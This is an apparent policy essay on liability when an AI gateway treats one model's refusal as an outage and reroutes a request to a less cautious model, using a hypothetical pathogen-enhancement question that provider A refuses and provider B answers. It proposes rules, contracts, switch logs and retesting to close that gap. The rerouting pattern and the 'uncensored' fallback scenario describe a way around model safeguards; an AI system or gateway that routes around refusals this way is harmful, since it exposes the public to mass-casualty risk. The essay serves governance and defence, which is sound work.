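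A provider doesn't know who uses each product built on its model, or what the product is for. If it had to pay for every misuse, it might block many more harmless questions, and the companies building those products would have more reason to switch to a less cautious rival. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control once others have downloaded it.

A refused the question, so holding it responsible for B's answer would punish it for something it tried to prevent. B can't excuse its answer by saying that another company passed the question on, because its model would probably have answered if the same customer had asked it directly. B's best defence is that its safeguards were reasonable given the information it had.

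The case for holding hosts responsible is strongest when they run open-weight models. The developer may have no access to the service, so the host may be the only outside company able to screen requests or suspend users who misuse the model. *Beyond Training* discusses proposals for cloud companies to keep records, verify customers' identities and enforce rules, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Hosts already bill their customers, which would make some of this easier.

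However, a host that checks the supplies company's identity would learn little about a visitor to the company's website. Checking individual requests would also mean handling huge volumes of automated traffic and reading private material. Stricter duties on large hosts could push some users to run models themselves, where no host can intervene. These problems are a reason to limit hosts' duties to serious misuse and the information they already have, such as repeated alerts from a classifier.

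### Gateways and deployers

Apart from the supplies company, a gateway may be the only company that can see both the refusal and the later answer. It also sets the defaults. If a gateway with 8 million users stopped treating refusals as outages unless a customer chose otherwise, many products would behave differently without each deployer having to discover the problem. That seems a modest duty, because the gateway would not have to judge whether any question was dangerous.

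Gateway developers can reply that the deployer chose the fallback models, and that a gateway running on the deployer's own machines is the deployer's software. A broad duty to judge requests would also require every gateway developer to understand hazards in biology, cybersecurity and many other fields. A gateway could do harm by blocking questions that both models would have rightly answered.

These replies are weaker when the gateway's router picks the model, because the operator then decides which models enter the pool and how much weight to give price, speed and quality. An operator that ignores safety in those decisions contributes to the risk in a way that an operator whose gateway follows a deployer's list does not. It should at least tell deployers whether safety affected the choice and let them exclude models that lack a particular safeguard.

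The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they know their own products and customers, and that they gain from switching models, through lower costs or fewer lost customers. Reed and colleagues would hold the company that uses AI in a regulated activity mainly responsible, while recognising that its suppliers also affect the risk.

They give three reasons why that company may not know enough. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential or be unaware of a risk themselves, or the risk may appear only when different companies' products interact. Fallback fits the last reason well. A's refusal and B's answer might each look acceptable when tested separately, and the loss of protection appears only when a gateway connects them.

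A deployer is still responsible for checking its fallback rules. They are in its own settings, and it can test them before launch with a few questions that a model has refused. But it would be unfair to expect a small company to discover a weakness that B had hidden, or to rebuild monitoring that needs data from thousands of other companies.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help screen tenants, and each use carries different risks. A rule for the model has to ignore these differences and rely on technical measures such as training compute, which are easy to define but often poor guides to harm. The paper recommends regulating particular uses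 and everyone whose decisions affect the risk.

The example of the supplies company supports this view, since the company is best placed to tell a routine question about a toxin from a worrying one. If regulators required every model to refuse questions about toxins, they would hurt approved laboratories and still miss dangers that depend on what the company sells.

Some hazards, though, are much the same in every product. A travel agency has no reason to write a rule against helping with biological weapons, and probably wouldn't think to test for it. Preventing mass-casualty weapons comes close to being a regulatory goal common to all uses of a general-purpose model, although Wang and colleagues object that these uses share no such goal. For this kind of harm, a duty on the provider protects people even when the deployer has never considered the risk.

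Duties on model providers are best suited to extreme harms that can be recognised with little context. They should apply to every model capable enough to add to the danger, because otherwise a deployer could switch to an equally capable model whose provider had no such duty. Rules on how models are used are better suited to areas such as reagent sales, fair hiring and medical advice. Neither kind of rule covers a gateway that overrides a correct refusal by sending the request to another model, so this kind of fallback needs its own rules.

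### One refused question under each allocation

Suppose a visitor asks the supplies company's assistant for help making a microbe more dangerous. A's classifier blocks the question, but the gateway treats the block as an error and sends the question to B, whose model gives useful instructions. The visitor follows them and people fall ill. The table shows what each company could have done if the law had made it responsible.

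| Company responsible | What it could have done | Would that have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Forbidden customers to resend refused questions | Unlikely, because A couldn't see the second request |
| Provider B | Trained its model to refuse, or screened the question | Yes, if the safeguard worked |
| B's host, if separate | Screened the question or suspended a repeat misuser | Possibly |
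| Gateway | Kept refusals out of fallback by default | Yes, unless the company changed the default |
| Supplies company | Used B only during outages, or screened B's answers | Yes for the first, and possibly for the second |

A is the least to blame, since it had already done what it could to protect the public. A contract term against resending refused questions might deter some deployers, but A would have trouble enforcing it, for the same reasons that other usage rules are hard to enforce.

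B and the supplies company could each have prevented this harm, and both should answer for it. If only B were responsible, the company would be free to look for whichever provider refuses least. B would also have little reason to improve a model that thousands of other products use if the company bore all the responsibility. The company's share should depend on what it knew and could reasonably have tested.

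The facts could shift these shares:

- If B had claimed a biology classifier that it did not run, B should bear more.
- If the gateway had reported A's refusal to the company as a server fault, the gateway should bear more.
- If the company had chosen an "uncensored" model in order to answer everything A refused, most of the responsibility should be its own.

The result also differs if an ordinary outage kept A from seeing the question, because then nobody overrode a refusal. The company would still be responsible for choosing a reasonable backup, but the gateway would have worked correctly.

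### Contract terms

Written agreements could make a switch safer if they specified what will change for the deployer. A useful contract would list the safeguards on each route, require the provider to give notice before weakening one, and state who monitors the traffic and for how long. The contract with the gateway could require it to report refusals separately from outages.

Article 25 allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary standard contract terms for high-risk systems. Other companies could use them too, which would help small deployers that cannot negotiate with a large provider. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that European Parliament officials went further in March 2026 and provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model providers, with penalties for breaches. That was Parliament's position before negotiations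 with member states, not the final law.

Contracts work less well when software chooses a service at runtime. Schnurr's companion paper notes that the operator of a web service may not know that an AI agent is using it for a high-risk purpose. A deployer with an open-ended router has a similar problem, unless it limits the router to companies that have accepted its terms.

### Disclosure and records

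A provider could tell the deployer which safeguards checked each request, who ran them and what they found. If other providers reported the category of each block, as Anthropic usually does, and all used a common format, the supplies company could see that A had blocked a question for biological risk and that B had no biology classifier. It could then stop the fallback automatically. The details should go to the deployer but not the visitor, because they would help an attacker find the weakest route.

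Companies are unlikely to publish enough unless required to. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. US law requires them to disclose risks that matter to investors, so they have less reason to mention harm to other people.

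Disclosure can still change behaviour when someone can act on it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Information about safeguards would probably help most if it were specific enough for deployers to use when choosing a model and for regulators to check.

After an accident, investigators need to know which model answered and why the gateway chose it. A basic record for each switch would contain:

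- the model and version that the application requested
- the model, version and host that answered
- whether an outage, a refusal or a routing rule caused the switch
- the version of the system prompt and filter settings in use
- any safeguard that blocked or flagged the request

None of these entries has to contain the customer's words, so companies can keep them with less risk to privacy than full conversations. Companies could easily add the reason for the switch to their existing gateway logs, and this would settle many of the disputes described above.

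But these records are reliable only if companies are honest. *Beyond Training* considers deployers that lie about which model they run, and finds no existing control adequate against a highly capable state acting as the deployer. Regulators could catch ordinary false records by comparing the deployer's log with those of the gateway and provider. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no outside log to compare. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public, so outsiders may never learn whether a model switch was involved.

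### Retesting after a switch

Requiring full safety tests after every change would be too expensive for many small products and impossible for a router that changes models all day. It could also discourage useful upgrades. Schnurr warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification would make companies afraid to improve their systems.

The amount of testing could instead depend on what changed and how dangerous the product's subject is. Schnurr recommends that the AI Office learn from draft guidance for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which asks whether a software update creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. The supplies company could apply the same idea:

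1. Moving A's model to another host would require a check that classifiers, filters and monitoring still worked.
2. Upgrading to A's next model would also require tests of hazardous biology and the dosing rule.
3. Adding B's model would require those tests, plus a test of the complete fallback path.
4. Using an automatic router would require approval of each model before it entered the pool, and repeat tests on a schedule.

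The company could give one employee responsibility for the list of permitted models, much as the EU code requires model providers to assign ownership of systemic risks. That person would need the authority to remove a model, even if that raised costs or left customers without a backup.

Providers and hosts could reduce the cost by sharing test results for their complete services, including classifiers. The company would still have to test its own prompt and fallback settings, but it would not have to pay biologists to repeat work B had already done well. Independent testers would have to check a sample of these results, since B has an interest in making its service look safe.

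Retesting only the part that changed can miss effects elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that makes the ratings more accurate could make the alarms unreliable, because their thresholds were set for the old scale. Similarly, if the supplies company's filter had learned to recognise harmful answers by A's writing style, it might miss the same content from B. The company should therefore test B's answers with the filter in place.
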